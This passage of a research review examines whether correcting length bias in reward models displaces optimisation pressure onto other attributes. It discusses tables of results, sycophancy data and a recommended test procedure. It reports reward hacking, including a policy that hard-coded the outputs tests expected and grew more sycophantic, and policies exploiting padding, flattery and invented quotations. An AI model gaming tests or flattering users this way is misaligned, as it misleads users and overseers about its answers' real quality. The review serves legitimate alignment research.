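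There is also independent evidence that Skywork-Reward-V2 has other weaknesses a policy could exploit. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy rewrote answers without changing their length and found 10 attributes, out of 17 candidates, that the reward model favoured but a strong language-model judge rated unfavourably. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. The audit did not measure confidence, and a policy will not necessarily find every such weakness.

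### Two published corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues then tested two corrections that developers might use. The first, from Huang and colleagues, uses local regression to fit a curve of score against length, then subtracts that curve from the scores. The second comes from *One Bias After Another* (2026), which shares three authors with *Reward Bias Substitution*. It compares the reward model's last-layer activations on long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction that separates them, and removes that direction from the activations before the model computes the score.

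For each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, before and after correction. The correlations in the next table are between score and length among the answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts. The win rates are length-controlled and compare the corrected reward model's choices with the original's, so 50% means no change.

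| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, local regression | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, local regression | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
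| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

When the researchers pooled the answers to all prompts, local regression reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers it made the three Skywork models favour short answers instead of long ones.

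On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same method instead made four of the five reward models depend more on length, and all five ended up favouring longer answers within each problem. This is probably again because the method pools prompts, and harder problems tend to get longer answers and lower scores. The RewardBench 2 model chose correctly 71.5% of the time before the correction and 67.9% after it, while the accuracy of each of the other four changed by less than a percentage point.

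Removing the direction did better, probably because the direction is estimated from answers to the same prompt. It moved the AlpacaEval correlation towards zero for all five reward models and improved the choices of four. But it produced the largest loss in the table, 46.2%, on the one model that had slightly favoured short answers. It hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K, apart from a 3.6-point gain for DeBERTa.

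These results show a gap between the pooled audit and the within-prompt comparison that matters, but they do not establish substitution. Lamparth and colleagues tracked only length here, so they cannot tell whether optimisation pressure moved to another attribute. They also left the strength of the local regression at its default, and the method's win rates all lie within two percentage points of 50%. Measuring correlations within prompts would have exposed much of the problem without any new theory.

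Best-of-n applies only limited optimisation pressure. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports four reinforcement learning runs that optimised a length-corrected score directly. The score came from a frozen critic, a model that rates each answer, and each run subtracted a different amount of the critic's length curve, which relates score to answer length. As the correction grew stronger, answer length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The uncorrected score had favoured short answers, and the full correction reversed that. No run produced a large, lasting gain in accuracy, not even the one in which length barely changed, so controlling length was evidently not enough.

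### Length and sycophancy in eight chat models

Pressure can move from one attribute to another only if the two are linked in the policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a link by reanalysing 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts describing a personal conflict. Other Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault, so an answer that endorsed the poster's behaviour was probably sycophantic.

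After controlling for the model and the post, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), which is plausible because telling people they were wrong requires explanation. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy. However, when sycophancy was measured by a separate yes-or-no verdict from each model, the difference fell to 15 characters, with an interval that includes zero. The two measures agreed on only 72% of answers. The data are observational, and in the GRPO experiment shorter answers did not come with more sycophancy.

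Other evidence suggests that these faults can increase or decrease together. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to exploit a reward model on programming tasks, for instance by hard-coding the outputs that the tests expected. The policy became 22.5% more sycophantic, although it received no direct reward for sycophancy. They also found that padding and flattery look nearly the same in the reward model's internal activations. If two faults exploit the same weakness, repairing it should reduce both, contrary to the substitution argument.

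Their own defence uses this overlap. A second network, the auditor, takes the reward model's activations as input and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. Training multiplies the reward by a power of that probability. On Llama 3.1 8B, PPO raised the rate of sycophancy from 34.1% to 67.6% with an ordinary reward, but only to 36.4% with the auditor. In a separate experiment on length, answers averaged 142 tokens before training, 341 after training with the ordinary reward and 157 with the auditor. An auditor trained on one fault also helped suppress the others. However, the main comparison reports each fault only in the experiment designed for it, so it does not show how sycophantic the policies became when length was corrected.

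### What 30 published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues looked for the necessary evidence in 30 papers on correcting rewards, including those on most of the best-known methods for length, and found it in none of them.

| Evidence in the paper or in later tests | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other attributes were not adequately tracked | 12 |
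| No measurement that isolates the correction's effect on a policy's quality | 13 |

The five cases with a fall include length balancing by Singhal and colleagues and the two corrections in the best-of-64 test. The most debatable case is the DPO length penalty of Park and colleagues, which lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45% in one setting on Reddit summaries. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each figure comes from a single training run.

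The other 25 papers lack evidence of a clean success, but that doesn't mean their corrections failed. Twelve of them report better results on a held-out evaluation after the correction, and a developer could reasonably act on that. The standard is also strict, because a change in any untargeted nuisance attribute rules out a clean success. But the papers omit measurements that could plausibly reveal problems. None of them measured confidence in a trained policy's answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests for sycophancy, but only in the reward model, by checking whether it favours answers that are flattering and wrong.

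The published version of Crome, Srivastava and colleagues' method of training on rewritten answers, comes closer than most papers to measuring the effects of optimisation. It adds policies trained with DPO, whose answers were slightly shorter than those of policies trained on the ordinary reward. It also reports that, under best-of-n sampling, the chosen answer refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than with the ordinary reward. Such a small increase would not worry most developers.

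### Whether changing the data avoids the problem

The impossibility proof compares reward scores before and after a correction. It applies however the developer produced the corrected scores, so it also covers reward models retrained on balanced pairs, rewrites or ties. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion to hold for DPO on altered pairs, which involves no separate reward model, but they do not prove it.

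Displacement can happen inside the reward model, even before anyone trains a policy. In the linear model of tie training, ties that differed only in length moved most of the weight on length to lists. Patterning likewise taught a real reward model to prefer short refusals, which Wang and colleagues noticed only because RM-Bench includes harmless requests that sound alarming. An audit can catch displacement within the reward model if it includes questions that expose it, but it cannot show how strongly a policy will exploit the displaced preference.

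Lamparth and colleagues also cite *One Bias After Another*, which found that some leading reward models now favour short answers so strongly that they penalise correct but wordy mathematics. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to control length in the training data. This explanation is doubtful for Skywork-Reward-V2, because its filter did not select pairs by length, and all three Skywork models in the best-of-64 test still favoured longer answers on AlpacaEval.

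Changing the data has an advantage over subtracting from a finished score. New pairs can teach the reward model to recognise quality, so that its scores depend less on any surface attribute, and ties can vary many attributes at once. Both should leave the policy with fewer surface attributes to exploit. This remains an open question, because the studies of tie training and patterning did not track several attributes while a policy was being optimised.

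### The recommended test

Lamparth and colleagues turn their second proof into a set of checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias. Their own GRPO experiment covers only part of it, with one reward model and one starting policy. In order, the steps are:

1. List the nuisance attributes to track. The minimum is length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and formatting and hedging are sensible additions. Choose a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's criteria, such as answers that one can check against a key.
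2. Estimate the correction from differences between answers to the same prompt. Record the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set before and after the correction, and preferably rescale the corrected scores to the original spread.
3. Take one starting policy and optimise it twice, once against the original reward and once against the corrected one. Best-of-n sampling or a short run of PPO or GRPO will do.
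4. Measure quality and every listed attribute on the answers that each policy writes. Treat a difference as zero if it is within about two standard errors.
5. Use the two results, the change in quality and the changes in untargeted attributes, to classify the outcome.
6. If quality has not improved, repeat the test with only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction does better than no correction, the full version was too strong. If none does, the attribute was carrying real information about quality, and a weaker correction will not help.
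7. Repeat the test with a second starting policy from a different model family. A reward model may favour the phrasing of its own base model, as *One Bias After Another* warns, and so inflate the scores of a policy built on that model.
8. Estimate the correction again on an audit set with different judges, for example people instead of a language model, and check whether the outcome is the same.
9. Report the outcome for each combination of reward model and starting policy, and claim only that no displacement occurred among the attributes on the list.
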